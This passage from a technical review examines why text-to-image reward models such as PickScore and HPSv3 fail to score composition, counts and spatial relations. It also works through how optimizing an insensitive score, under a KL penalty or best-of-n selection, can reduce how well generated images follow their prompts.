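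Shen, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *STAR* that RL post-training methods such as *Flow-GRPO* also apply a single score with equal strength to every region of the image, regardless of which regions determined it. *STAR* instead extracts the key components of the prompt, locates them using the generator's own attention, and updates those regions more strongly than the rest. This raised the GenEval score of a *Flow-GRPO* generator from 0.95 to 0.976. A requested background would benefit only if the extraction step counted it as a key component, which GenEval's prompts cannot test.

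### Generators and scorers on long prompts

*DetailMaster* measures how much of a long prompt the generated image follows. Jiao and colleagues started from detailed captions of real photographs and used language models and VLMs to add attributes, positions, relations and scene details. This produced 4,116 prompts, all longer than 100 tokens. A pipeline built around a VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, locates each object in the image and checks the requirements one by one. The table gives the percentage of requirements met.

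| Generator | Object attributes | Person attributes | Positions | Relations | Background | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-XL | 24.4 | 16.7 | 11.0 | 9.8 | 27.5 | 68.9 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 51.5 | 34.9 | 41.6 | 47.5 | 95.8 | 94.8 |
| Qwen-Image | 51.0 | 39.3 | 47.0 | 60.0 | 98.4 | 96.1 |
| GPT Image-1 | 59.4 | 40.4 | 53.9 | 63.1 | 97.5 | 97.7 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 57.5 | 35.9 | 46.5 | 62.4 | 98.8 | 98.5 |

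Strong generators now rarely get the general background wrong. SD-XL, which reads prompts through CLIP encoders, misses most backgrounds, while the four newer generators get at least 95% right. The newer generators instead lose the details of particular objects and people. In GPT Image-1's pictures, 91.8% of attributes were correct for the objects the checker found, compared with 59.4% of all required object attributes. So about a third of the required attributes belonged to objects the checker did not find, either because the generator left them out or because the checker overlooked them.

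The absolute figures depend heavily on the judge. Replacing Qwen2.5-VL-7B with InternVL3-9B raises GPT Image-1's measured accuracy on relations from 63.1% to 82.5% but hardly changes the ranking of the generators. Jiao and colleagues also found that accuracy on attributes, positions and relations fell as prompts grew from under 250 tokens to over 400. Part of the drop came from wrong attributes on objects that were present, so missing objects do not explain all of it.

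Four versions of SD-XL were trained to separate the effect of the input limit from that of training prompt length. Each had a limit of 77 or 512 tokens and was trained on short or long prompts. Raising the limit alone increased accuracy on relations from 8.4% to 10.1%. Long training prompts alone increased it to 10.7%, and both together increased it to 13.1%. For background and style, the higher limit helped more than the longer training prompts did. These results concern generators, but they fit the finding about Long-CLIP that a larger window does not by itself make an encoder use late text well.

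Evidence on how reward models score long prompts is thinner. Jiao and colleagues published average scores for images from four generators, mainly to show that other metrics can run on their prompts. HPSv2.1, an updated HPSv2, gave SD-XL 0.283 and ParaDiffusion, a generator trained on long prompts, 0.273. But ParaDiffusion got 83.7% of backgrounds right, three times SD-XL's share, and correctly depicted more than twice as many relations. The input limit could explain SD-XL's higher score, because SD-XL and HPSv2.1 both use CLIP to encode prompts and would miss the same text near the end. HPSv2.1 may also just give higher scores to images that look like SD-XL's. ImageReward ranked the two generators in the opposite order, giving SD-XL 0.08 and ParaDiffusion 0.16.

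*TIT-Score* (2025) compared existing metrics with human rankings of images for 200 long prompts. Most of the metrics correlated poorly with the rankings.

### Scoring one sentence at a time

Liu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Long-Text Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, used 5,000 images with long captions to measure how often reward models ranked the right image first for its caption. Given only the first 77 tokens of each caption, PickScore did so for 54.0% of captions and HPSv2 for 42.3%.

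Part of the problem was that some images score well whatever the prompt asks for, because the text vectors of different prompts share a common direction and these images' vectors point that way. This effect is similar to the term $a(x)$ in the caption test. Removing the common direction raised PickScore to 67.6% and HPSv2 to 67.9%. The untuned CLIP model reached 85.8% under the same conditions, so preference training seems to have weakened the match between images and detailed text. These results are evidence about the reward models themselves, although telling apart 5,000 different scenes is a different task from ranking several images made from one prompt.

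Their remedy is to split the prompt into $K$ segments, usually sentences, score the image against each, and average:

$$r(x, c) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r(x, c_k).$$

Applying this to existing reward models made them worse. PickScore fell from 54.0% to 31.8% and HPSv2 from 42.3% to 16.7%. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a new model, Denscore, on Pick-a-Pic's preference pairs together with long captions from a vision-language model. The training loss compares the two images' average scores, so nobody had to label individual sentences. With the common direction removed, Denscore ranked the right image first for 91.9% of captions.

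Segment scoring avoids the input limit as long as each sentence fits into 77 tokens. It also lets every sentence start at the first position, which should reduce the bias against late text, and it shows which parts of the prompt an image misses. In one example, a four-sentence prompt describes a volcanic eruption and ends with a group of people on a rocky outcrop. One image scores 20.1 on that last sentence and the other scores 8.4, though the second does better on the lava. Their average scores are 22.4 and 19.8, respectively.

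Averaging still dilutes each sentence's effect. The people account for a difference of 11.7 on their own sentence but only 2.9 in the final score, and in a prompt of twenty sentences they would account for 0.6. The image is also still represented by a single vector, so a bias towards large objects can persist. Splitting the prompt causes a new problem when sentences depend on each other. For example, "its handle is chipped" is hard to interpret without the sentence that introduced the cup. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that prompts with complex dependencies remain unsolved. Their loss also pushes up the preferred image's score on every sentence, even one that the other image matched better.

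Liu and colleagues then used Denscore to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, with the weight of the common direction cut to 0.3. At full weight, the images drifted towards the same look whatever the prompt. On *DetailMaster*, the resulting generator gets 77.0% of backgrounds right, up from 22.0% for the original, and 19.2% of relations, up from 5.9%. Much of this improvement may come from other changes, because they had first altered the generator to read whole prompts and trained it on about two million images with long captions. In their own evaluation, that earlier stage raised VQAScore from 84.6 to 86.2, and training on Denscore raised it to 87.2.

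## Why reward models miss composition

A reward model can miss composition because its encoder never learned it, because the preference data don't require it, or because tuning on those data weakens an ability the model already had. These causes arise in that order and need different fixes.

### Contrastive training and word order

PickScore and HPSv2 both started as CLIP models, so they began with whatever CLIP had learned about word order. CLIP's training is contrastive. It takes a batch of $N$ images with their captions, computes the similarity $s_{ij}$ between every image $i$ and every caption $j$, and minimizes for each image

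$$-\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ is a scaling constant. A second term does the same for each caption across the images. The loss is low when the true caption is more similar to the image than the other captions in the batch are.

Suppose the image shows three red cups to the left of a blue plate, and the other captions in the batch describe a wedding, a motorbike and a beach. The words "cups" and "plate" are enough to pick out the right caption. Word order would matter only if the batch also contained a caption that placed the cups to the right of the plate, and a random sample of web captions almost never includes one.

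*When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) measured how far these models treat a caption as an unordered collection of words. Its benchmark has more than 50,000 cases, most of which pair a photograph with a true caption and one that swaps two objects or two attributes ("the horse is eating the grass", "the grass is eating the horse"). CLIP scored the true caption higher in 59% of the relation cases and 62% of the attribute cases, where guessing gives 50%. For "to the left of" and "to the right of" it got 49%. BLIP, the model that ImageReward builds on, reached 88% on attributes but was also at chance on left and right. ImageReward shows the same pattern in the caption tests.

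Yuksekgonul and colleagues also checked whether the standard test of such encoders requires word order at all. In that test, a model must find the caption of each of 5,000 photographs in a pool of all their captions. CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 50.3% of the photographs. When all the words in every caption were shuffled, it did so for 34.1%, while random picks would succeed far less than 1% of the time. They call such losses marginal, which understates a drop of about a third, though some of the drop may only reflect how little scrambled text resembles CLIP's training captions. Still, most of the task is clearly solvable without word order.

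If the lack of similar captions in a batch is the cause, adding some should help. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with swapped captions and similar images in each batch, and accuracy rose from 59% to 80% on relations and from 62% to 71% on attributes. Fine-tuning on the same photographs without these additions reached only 64% on relations. Among the relations, accuracy rose from 57% to 100% for "eating" and from 47% to 99% for "wearing", but stayed at 50% for left and right. A likely reason is that "the grass is eating the horse" is implausible whatever the photograph shows, so the text encoder can learn to give it a low score without using the image. Swapping left and right produces an equally plausible caption, so the model needs the image to tell which is true.

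### Binding information that the comparison misses

The bag-of-words finding did not show whether CLIP's vectors lack information about binding or whether the comparison between them fails to use it. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) distinguished between these possibilities in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, using rendered scenes of two objects. When CLIP had to match an image to either "red cube and blue sphere" or "blue cube and red sphere", its accuracy was between 50% and 56% on three datasets.

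The researchers then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict one fact from a fixed vector. Each probe predicted the colour of one object, such as the cube, from the image vector alone or the text vector alone. On one dataset with eight colours, the probes were 96% accurate on images and 100% accurate on text, even for combinations of colour and object absent from their training data. Guessing would give 12%, but probes on encoders deliberately trained to ignore binding still reached 66% on images and 85% on text. CLIP's vectors contain more information about which colour belongs to which object than those encoders' vectors do, though the margin for text is modest.

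Another experiment used images full of green spheres and red cubes, with a single red sphere added to half of the images. Every image contained red objects and spheres, so a list of colours and shapes would be nearly the same with or without the red sphere. A linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors detected the red sphere with more than 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects, but matching the same vectors to captions did no better than chance.

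Both vectors therefore contain the information, but in forms that don't match. Koishigarina and colleagues partly fixed this without changing CLIP. They multiplied each text vector $\mathbf{c}$ by a learned matrix $A$ before comparing it with the image vector $\mathbf{v}$, so the similarity became $\langle \mathbf{v}, A\mathbf{c} \rangle$, and trained only $A$, using captions with swapped attributes. Accuracy on the eight-colour scenes rose from 58% to 95%. On SugarCrepe's swaps, which use real photographs, it rose only from 62% to 74%. On a test of spatial relations, the matrix gave no improvement until the training data included spatial captions. The evidence that both vectors contain the information is thus strong for colours in simple scenes and much weaker for left and right.

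Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, offer an explanation for the mismatch. Suppose that the vector for a scene were just the sum of a vector for each concept in it:

$$\mathbf{u}_{\text{red}} + \mathbf{u}_{\text{cup}} + \mathbf{u}_{\text{blue}} + \mathbf{u}_{\text{plate}}.$$

If CLIP's vector for a scene were just the sum of vectors for its colours and objects, red cups with a blue plate would have the same vector as blue cups with a red plate. Sums of this kind account for up to 84% of the variance in CLIP's text vectors and 71% in its image vectors. The rest includes information about which colour belongs to which object, but that information follows no simple rule. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's vectors from a list of the objects in a scene. The predictions for unfamiliar objects usually contained the right colours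 and shapes, but for image vectors they contained the right combinations less than 20% of the time. CLIP seems to have memorized combinations one by one, separately for images and text. If so, nothing would make its image and text vectors match for a new combination.

Dual encoders can learn binding even with a single vector per input. Uselis and colleagues also trained pairs of encoders from scratch on synthetic scenes of up to two objects. Accuracy on unseen objects was close to perfect once the training data covered enough of the possible ones. With 125,000 possible objects, this happened between 30% and 40% coverage. No real dataset is this systematic, so the experiment doesn't show that larger collections of web captions would teach binding.

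VLMs avoid the problem in another way, by processing the words and image patches together instead of encoding them separately and comparing the two vectors. Su and colleagues scored the captions with an untuned VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using its probability of answering "Yes", as VQAScore does. It got 97.0% on WhatsUp and 95.7% on SugarCrepe's swaps, far above CLIP on both.

### Why preference pairs can be fitted without the prompt

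A better encoder doesn't help if the training data don't make use of its abilities. To explain what reward models fail to learn from preference pairs, Su and colleagues split the score as in the caption test, $r(x,c) = a(x) + m(x,c)$, where $a(x)$ is the image-only part and $m(x,c)$ is the prompt-dependent part.

A preference pair has one prompt and two images, so its loss becomes

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\big[a(x_w) - a(x_l)\big] + \big[m(x_w,c) - m(x_l,c)\big]\Big).$$

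The loss depends only on the sum of the two brackets. Suppose people preferred an image that had the cups on the correct side and also had better light. If the reward model gives this image a lead of 3 for the light and nothing for the position, the loss is about 0.05. Training on this pair will then barely change the model, even though its score doesn't depend on which side the cups are on.

For a shared-image pair, $a(x)$ cancels and the loss is

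$$-\log \sigma\big(m(x,c_w) - m(x,c_l)\big).$$

A model that scores both captions equally has a loss of 0.69, and only a change in the prompt-dependent part can reduce it.

Ordinary pairs contain some information about composition. When a prompt asks for three cups and people choose a dull image with three over a beautiful one with four, the part of the reward that depends only on the image predicts the wrong winner. Such cases matter less the rarer they are. If a spatial relation decided 3% of pairs, a reward model insensitive to relations would still get half of those right by chance, and its accuracy would fall by only 1.5 points. Noise in human choices can hide a difference of that size.

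How developers build preference datasets probably makes such cases even rarer. In the dataset behind HPSv2, the images in a pair come from different sources, usually two generators. Wu and colleagues found that annotators agreed more often when the generators differed more in quality. Agreement was 65.2% for two versions of Stable Diffusion, but 93.1% for Stable Diffusion 2.0 against GLIDE, a generator that appears only in the test set. A score based only on how closely an image resembled the better generator's output would rank many of the easy test pairs correctly without using the prompt.

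They also had ChatGPT rewrite user prompts to remove most of the style words. One prompt asking for a "renaissance oil painting" of the goddess Isis, with several named artists, became a plain sentence about a regal depiction of her. The rewriting made prompts easier for annotators to understand and removed a bias towards certain artists' names. It also left fewer pairs that test whether an image has the requested style, which is one kind of peripheral content.

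The dataset for HPSv3 adds about 58,000 real photographs. Ma and colleagues kept the photographs with the top 10% of aesthetic scores in each category, had VLMs caption them, and gave the captions to generators as prompts. When a photograph is paired with an image generated from its caption, the photograph is attractive because it was selected for that, and it usually matches the prompt because the prompt describes it. A preference for attractive photographs would therefore predict the winner about as well as checking the caption. Of the pairs annotated for HPSv3 itself, Ma and colleagues trained only on those with annotator confidence above 95%. This filter removes careless labels, but it probably also removes pairs on which some annotators chose the more attractive image and others chose the one with the correct count.

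### What annotators respond to

This can happen even if annotators notice composition, and there is some evidence that they do. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) had more than 40 AI researchers compare pairs of images from 14 open generators. One rater judged each pair overall and on six separate attributes, including aesthetics, composition (such as whether objects were in the right place) and object adherence. Overall judgments correlated strongly with aesthetics, but also with composition and every other attribute except object adherence.

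This is evidence that people don't judge images by beauty alone, but it is weaker than it looks because Parthasarathy and colleagues explicitly asked each rater about composition. Someone who has just been asked where the objects are is more likely to let their placement affect the overall judgment than a user clicking through Pick-a-Pic. A rater's overall impression can also influence the separate ratings, which would produce correlations even if composition had no effect of its own.

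Instructions to annotators differ between datasets. Pick-a-Pic's annotators chose by personal preference, while ImageReward's followed set criteria such as fidelity. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tested whether the wording matters by asking 47 people to rank sets of four faces, either by image fidelity and quality or by aesthetic preference. The participants believed that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. They tended to rank the more attractive of these two higher under both instructions ($p = 0.0018$ for fidelity and $p = 0.0006$ for aesthetics), but the effect was smaller under the fidelity instruction ($p = 0.028$).

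The same preference appears in the reward models. Mannering and colleagues edited 100 portraits, changing one of 40 facial attributes at a time, and scored every result under the caption "a photo of a face". For PickScore, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3, attractiveness was the attribute most strongly correlated with the score, at 0.64, 0.68 and 0.52. The correlation was 0.30 for ImageReward, and attractiveness was not among the five strongest attributes for untuned CLIP. Because the caption never changed and didn't ask for an attractive face, these results come close to showing the image-only part of the score directly. ImageReward's lower correlation is consistent with its stricter instructions, but it also uses a different encoder.

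This study can't show how often annotators choose a prettier image with the wrong number of objects, because its participants had no prompt to check the images against. Measuring that would require image pairs that vary beauty and correctness independently.

Some developers now treat preference scores as inherently incomplete. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains a reward model on about 5 million pairs of votes from the Arena leaderboard, covering more than 100 generators. The paper still says this reward doesn't explicitly monitor prompt adherence, and combines it with separate scores for requested and unwanted content.

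### Abilities lost in tuning

Training on preference pairs can even make a model worse at composition. HPSv3 is about 10 points better than the untuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B at predicting human preferences, but 16.6 points worse on Winoground and 11.0 points worse on WhatsUp (calculated before rounding). Su and colleagues treat Qwen2.5-VL-7B as HPSv3's starting point. However, Ma and colleagues name its predecessor, Qwen2-VL, so some of the gap may come from differences between the two VLMs rather than tuning.

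Two controlled runs avoid this problem. Su and colleagues tuned Qwen3-2B and SmolVLM2-2.2B, small VLMs from different developers, on ImageReward's preference pairs and tested each model before and after tuning. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | HPSv3 | Qwen3-2B | Qwen3-2B, tuned | SmolVLM2 | SmolVLM2, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 83.4 | 66.9 | 75.9 | 66.8 | 69.7 | 62.8 |
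| SugarCrepe Add | 98.3 | 79.9 | 98.2 | 93.7 | 93.1 | 89.4 |
| SugarCrepe Replace | 95.4 | 78.2 | 94.2 | 88.1 | 85.5 | 86.8 |
| SugarCrepe Swap | 95.7 | 72.1 | 93.4 | 84.4 | 83.3 | 71.4 |
| CV-Bench relations | 89.2 | 79.1 | 87.3 | 78.9 | 69.0 | 55.5 |
| WhatsUp | 97.0 | 85.9 | 91.2 | 73.2 | 76.4 | 59.8 |
| CV-Bench counts | 70.5 | 62.7 | 60.4 | 59.0 | 62.6 | 59.3 |
| CountBench | 85.9 | 87.2 | 82.8 | 82.9 | 69.7 | 70.5 |
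| Average of the eight | 89.4 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 78.4 | 76.1 | 69.4 |
| Human preferences | 56.6 | 66.8 | 55.3 | 66.3 | 55.7 | 58.4 |

Both small VLMs lost about 7 points on average, with the largest losses on positions and hardly any change on counting. SmolVLM2 lost nearly as much as Qwen3-2B but gained only 2.7 points on human preferences, so the loss isn't simply a trade-off for a comparable gain.

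In these runs, the researchers froze the image encoder and trained only the last nine layers of the language model and a new scoring head, which turns the final layer's output into a score. The language model therefore received the same image features before and after tuning, so the loss must arise later, in the trained layers or the scoring head.

Su and colleagues tried several ways to protect the lost abilities, all with Qwen3-2B and the same preference data:

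- **Smaller updates.** Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. At rank 8 it preserved slightly more visual ability than full tuning, at some cost in preference accuracy. At rank 2, or with only the last four layers trained, both effects were somewhat larger. No version came close to the untuned VLM.
- **Merging weights.** They averaged the weights of the untuned and tuned models, $(1-\lambda)\phi_{\text{base}} + \lambda\phi_{\text{tuned}}$. Preference accuracy was highest with no merging at all ($\lambda = 1$). On the visual tests, the merged models did worse than a straight line between the two endpoints would predict, especially at small $\lambda$. The scoring head always came from the tuned model, which may be part of the reason, since at small $\lambda$ it had to work with features it no longer fitted.
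- **Tuning the probability of "Yes".** They dropped the scoring head and applied the Bradley-Terry loss directly to the VLM's probability of answering "Yes". This kept most of the visual ability, but preference accuracy was about 2 points lower than with a head.

The formula may explain why tuning "Yes" fits preferences less well. Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so the model can never assign a preference a probability above $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, however clear the choice. The loss on a pair therefore can't fall below 0.31, and training keeps adjusting the model on pairs it already ranks correctly. Su and colleagues also attribute the result to the constrained form of the score, but they did not test scoring with the log-odds of "Yes", which would have no such limit.

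Overfitting doesn't seem to explain the damage, because in the experiments with smaller updates, early checkpoints did worse on the visual tests than later ones. That would make sense if a new scoring head used few of the VLM's features at first and gradually used more. Some of the loss might then resemble CLIP's problem with binding, where the information is present but the final score doesn't use it. Probes on the tuned models could check this, but Su and colleagues did not run any.

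### How much each cause contributes

For spatial relations, the encoder matters most. Replacing CLIP with an untuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B adds 48 points on WhatsUp, and HPSv3 keeps most of that gain after preference tuning. CLIP had no ability to judge position that tuning could damage, which explains the position results for PickScore and HPSv2.

Added objects show the opposite pattern. On SugarCrepe's additions, the untuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 8 points above CLIP, but HPSv3 scores 10 points below CLIP. HPSv3's stronger backbone can't explain its low score, which leaves the preference data and the tuning as possible causes. PickScore also scores below CLIP, but that comparison is less exact because PickScore started from a larger CLIP model.

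The backbones often miscount even before reward tuning. Without tuning, Qwen3-2B answers 60.4% of CV-Bench's counting questions correctly and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers 70.5%. A tuning method that preserved all their abilities would still produce a reward model that often scores an image with the wrong number of objects above a correct one.

The effects of the preference data and the tuning are harder to separate. When Su and colleagues added shared-image pairs to the preference data, Qwen3-2B averaged 85.3% on the visual tests, almost the same as before tuning, and still reached 66.3% on human preferences. That run used the same layers, scoring head and loss as the one that fell to 78.4%. So tuning doesn't have to cause the damage, but it does when nothing in the data penalizes scoring an image without regard to the prompt.

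More of the same data is unlikely to change that. HPSv3 learned from roughly ten times as many comparisons as ImageReward and started from a much stronger model than CLIP, but it still does worse than an untuned VLM on most of the visual tests. This isn't a controlled test of scale, because the backbone and the images changed too. But the algebra supports the same conclusion, since a million pairs that a model can fit through $a(x)$ constrain $m(x,c)$ no more than a thousand do.

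## How an insensitive score leads to unmet requirements

Suppose a prompt asks for three cups, and a reward model gives the same score to an image of three cups as to an image of four. After the generator is optimized for that score, it may draw three cups more often, less often, or as often as before, depending on whether its images with three cups also tend to have the features that raise the score.

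### What the best possible optimizer does

RL post-training maximizes the average score minus a KL penalty with weight $\beta$. For a single prompt, this objective has an exact solution, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. Write $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ for the original probability of image $x$ and $p(x)$ for the new one. The task is to maximize

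$$\sum_x p(x)\,r(x) - \beta \sum_x p(x) \log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_x p(x) = 1.$$

Setting the derivative for each $p(x)$ to zero, with a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint, gives

$$r(x) - \beta\left(\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimum multiplies each image's original probability by a factor that grows with its score, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the factor grow faster. Two images with the same score get the same factor, so one stays exactly as common relative to the other as it was before.

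Now take a property $h$, such as showing exactly three cups. Adding up the probabilities of all images with and without it gives the new odds:

$$\frac{P^*(h)}{P^*(\text{not } h)} = \frac{P_{\text{ref}}(h)}{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{not } h)} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid h\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{not } h\big]}.$$

The last fraction compares the average factor for images with the property to the average factor for images without it, and there are three possible outcomes:

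- If the fraction is 1, the property stays at its old rate. This happens when the score and the property are independent among the original generator's images.
- If the fraction is below 1, the property becomes rarer, because images with it tend to lack what the score rewards.
- If the fraction is above 1, the property becomes more common without any direct reward, because it tends to come with something that the score does reward.

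A blind spot doesn't guarantee the first outcome. Editing an image to add a fourth cup may not change its score, but the generator's images with three cups may still differ from those with four in lighting, framing or finish, which may affect the score.

### Gloss and count

In a made-up example, 30% of a generator's images for the cups prompt have the right count. Of those, 20% are glossy, compared with 50% of the images with a wrong count. The score is 1 for a glossy image and 0 for a matte one, whatever the count.

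| | Glossy | Matte | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right count | 6% | 24% | 30% |
| Wrong count | 35% | 35% | 70% |

At $\beta = 0.5$, the optimum multiplies the probability of every glossy image by $e^{2} \approx 7.39$ before rescaling. The correct images then have a total weight of $0.06 \times 7.39 + 0.24 \approx 0.68$ and the incorrect ones $0.35 \times 7.39 + 0.35 \approx 2.94$, so the share of correct images falls to $0.68 / 3.62 \approx 18.9\%$. Under unlimited selection, only glossy images remain, and $6/41 \approx 14.6\%$ of those are correct.

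The next table repeats the calculation for different values of $\beta$ and for two other generators. All three start with 30% of images correct.

| Share of glossy images | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.2$ | Unlimited selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of correct images, 50% of wrong ones | 23.6% | 18.9% | 14.9% | 14.6% |
| 41% of both | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 50% of correct images, 20% of wrong ones | 37.2% | 44.1% | 51.2% | 51.7% |

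A developer who tracks only the score can't tell which outcome is happening. In the first two rows, 41% of all images are glossy at the start and 84% are at $\beta = 0.5$, so the average score rises from 0.41 to 0.84 in both, even though one generator's counts become much worse.

Most reward models are at least slightly sensitive to composition. If the score also includes a bonus of 0.05 for the right count, the correct share in the first row at $\beta = 0.5$ rises from 18.9% to only 20.5%. Keeping it at 30% would take a bonus of about 0.31, nearly a third of the reward for gloss. With a much smaller $\beta$ of 0.01, the bonus of 0.05 would raise the correct share to 96%, because nearly all the images would be glossy and their scores would differ only by the count bonus. This recovery depends on gloss having a maximum. If images could always be a little glossier, gloss could continue to outweigh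 the count.

Best-of-n produces the same decline quickly. With four draws and ties broken at random, the user gets a correct image 17.8% of the time. The selected images are still fairly close to the original distribution in KL divergence. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) quotes a bound of $\log n - (n-1)/n$ on this divergence for best-of-n, which is 0.64 for four draws. Even under unlimited selection, the divergence in the example is only 0.89. Limiting the divergence therefore gives little protection against a fault that is already common in the original images.

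Wahi uses a generator with five possible outputs of known quality to show how much it matters which outputs a flawed score overrates. One flawed score overrates two poor outputs that make up 4% of the original distribution. As optimization for this score gets stronger, true quality rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40, because good outputs become more common at first but the overrated ones later dominate. A second flawed score overrates a worthless output that makes up half of the original distribution, and optimizing for it lowers quality from the start. The gloss example resembles the second case because glossy but wrong images already make up 35% of the total.

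These calculations all assume that training reaches the exact optimum, which may not happen in practice. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that when $\beta$ is small and a model can't represent the ideal distribution, training tends to concentrate on a few high-scoring outputs instead. The argument concerns models that write text one token at a time, but *Flow-GRPO* reports that image variety also collapsed without a KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure toward collapse to the objective of maximizing expected reward. The penalty can counteract that pressure but not remove it.

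If a generator collapses to one layout for the cups prompt, it will get the count right almost every time or almost never. The rate could then "stay at 30%" only as an average over many prompts or training runs, and users would see some prompts improve and others fail consistently.

### Correlation under best-of-n

Real scores vary continuously, which calls for a different calculation. Let $r$ be the score and $h$ a hidden quality, such as how well an image follows the prompt, each measured in standard deviations from its mean for the prompt. If they are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, then

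$$h = \rho\, r + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and is independent of $r$. Best-of-n selects on $r$ alone, so the average of $\varepsilon$ among the selected images is still zero. Therefore

$$\text{gain in } h = \rho \times \text{gain in } r.$$

The sign of $\rho$ determines which of the three outcomes occurs. On average, the best of 4 images scores 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 scores 1.77, and the best of 50 scores 2.25. With $\rho = 0.15$, going from 16 images to 50 adds 0.48 standard deviations to the score but only 0.07 to the hidden quality.

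The agreement between PickScore and GenEval 2 in the *CAST* comparison, at 52.5% to 56.7% of image pairs, gives a rough idea of how large $\rho$ might be. For two jointly normal quantities, the probability that they rank a random pair in the same order is

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \rho = \sin\big(\pi\,(\text{agreement} - \tfrac{1}{2})\big).$$

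This formula converts the agreement figures into correlations of about 0.08 to 0.21. These values are only illustrative, because nobody has shown that the scores are normally distributed. GenEval 2's probably aren't, since they are probabilities that often lie close to 1. Noise in GenEval 2 also makes the correlations too low. If GenEval 2 ordered only 75% of pairs correctly, and its errors were unrelated to PickScore's, PickScore's correlation with true correctness would be about 0.11 to 0.30 by the same formula.

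For a pass-or-fail requirement such as object count, suppose that an image is correct when its hidden quality exceeds a threshold, and that 30% of images are correct. If the score's correlation with that quality is 0.08, best-of-16 would raise the share of correct images to about 35%. With a correlation of 0.21, the share would reach 44%. A score that ranked the images perfectly would select a correct one 99.7% of the time. Under these assumptions, selection with the weakly correlated scores raises the share of correct images but misses most of the improvement available in the same sixteen images.

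A single correlation for composition as a whole can hide differences between requirements. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling*, tested spatial relations separately, using 365 pairs of images. They made both images in a pair with the same generator, but changed one to three spatial relations in the prompt for the second, and had people check the results. PickScore gave the higher score to the correct image in 50.9% of pairs, ImageReward in 47.9% and HPSv2.1 in 46.3%. With a sampling error of about 2.6 percentage points, none of these is clearly different from chance. HPSv3 reached 65.2%.

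The caption tests showed the same pattern for positions, so that failure carries over to images. For the older reward models, this result suggests the first outcome, in which correct positions stay about as common as before. Tang and colleagues' two images came from different prompts, so the correlation among one generator's images for a single prompt could still be positive or negative.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* adds some indirect evidence. Scores based only on the image, including an aesthetics score, consistently correlated only weakly with human ratings of composition. This suggests that beauty and correctness may be mostly unrelated. However, the ratings covered images from many prompts, so averaging could hide a strong conflict on particular prompts.

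### When an omitted attribute has to fall

In the gloss example, the share of correct images fell because of how often gloss and a wrong count occurred together in the original generator. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a different reason for a fall, a limit on resources. They describe the state of the world by $L$ attributes that people care about, with these assumptions:

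- People's utility $U$ is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute.
- A constraint $C(s) \le 0$ limits which states $s$ are feasible. $C$ is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so at the limit one attribute can rise only if another falls.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The optimizer maximizes a proxy that is continuous and strictly increasing but depends on fewer than $L$ of the attributes.
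- Optimization is complete, meaning that the proxy reaches, or gets arbitrarily close to, its highest feasible value.

Their first theorem is that if the process settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum there. If one were higher, the optimizer could lower it slightly to make room for raising an attribute the proxy includes.

A final state of this kind need not be bad for people, but the second theorem shows when it must be. It requires that for every utility level $u$, the set of states that are both feasible and at least as good as $u$ is compact. Roughly, any state far enough out in any direction is either impossible or worse than $u$. Under that condition, for any $u$, any such proxy and any omitted attribute, complete optimization of the proxy brings utility down to $u$ or below if the omitted attribute's minimum is low enough. Without compactness, this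 guarantee fails.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommender whose four attributes are ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best state has 5 of each and a utility of 20. If no attribute can be negative, optimizing only revenue and engagement quality raises both to about 7.1, drives the other two to zero, and results in a utility of 14.1.

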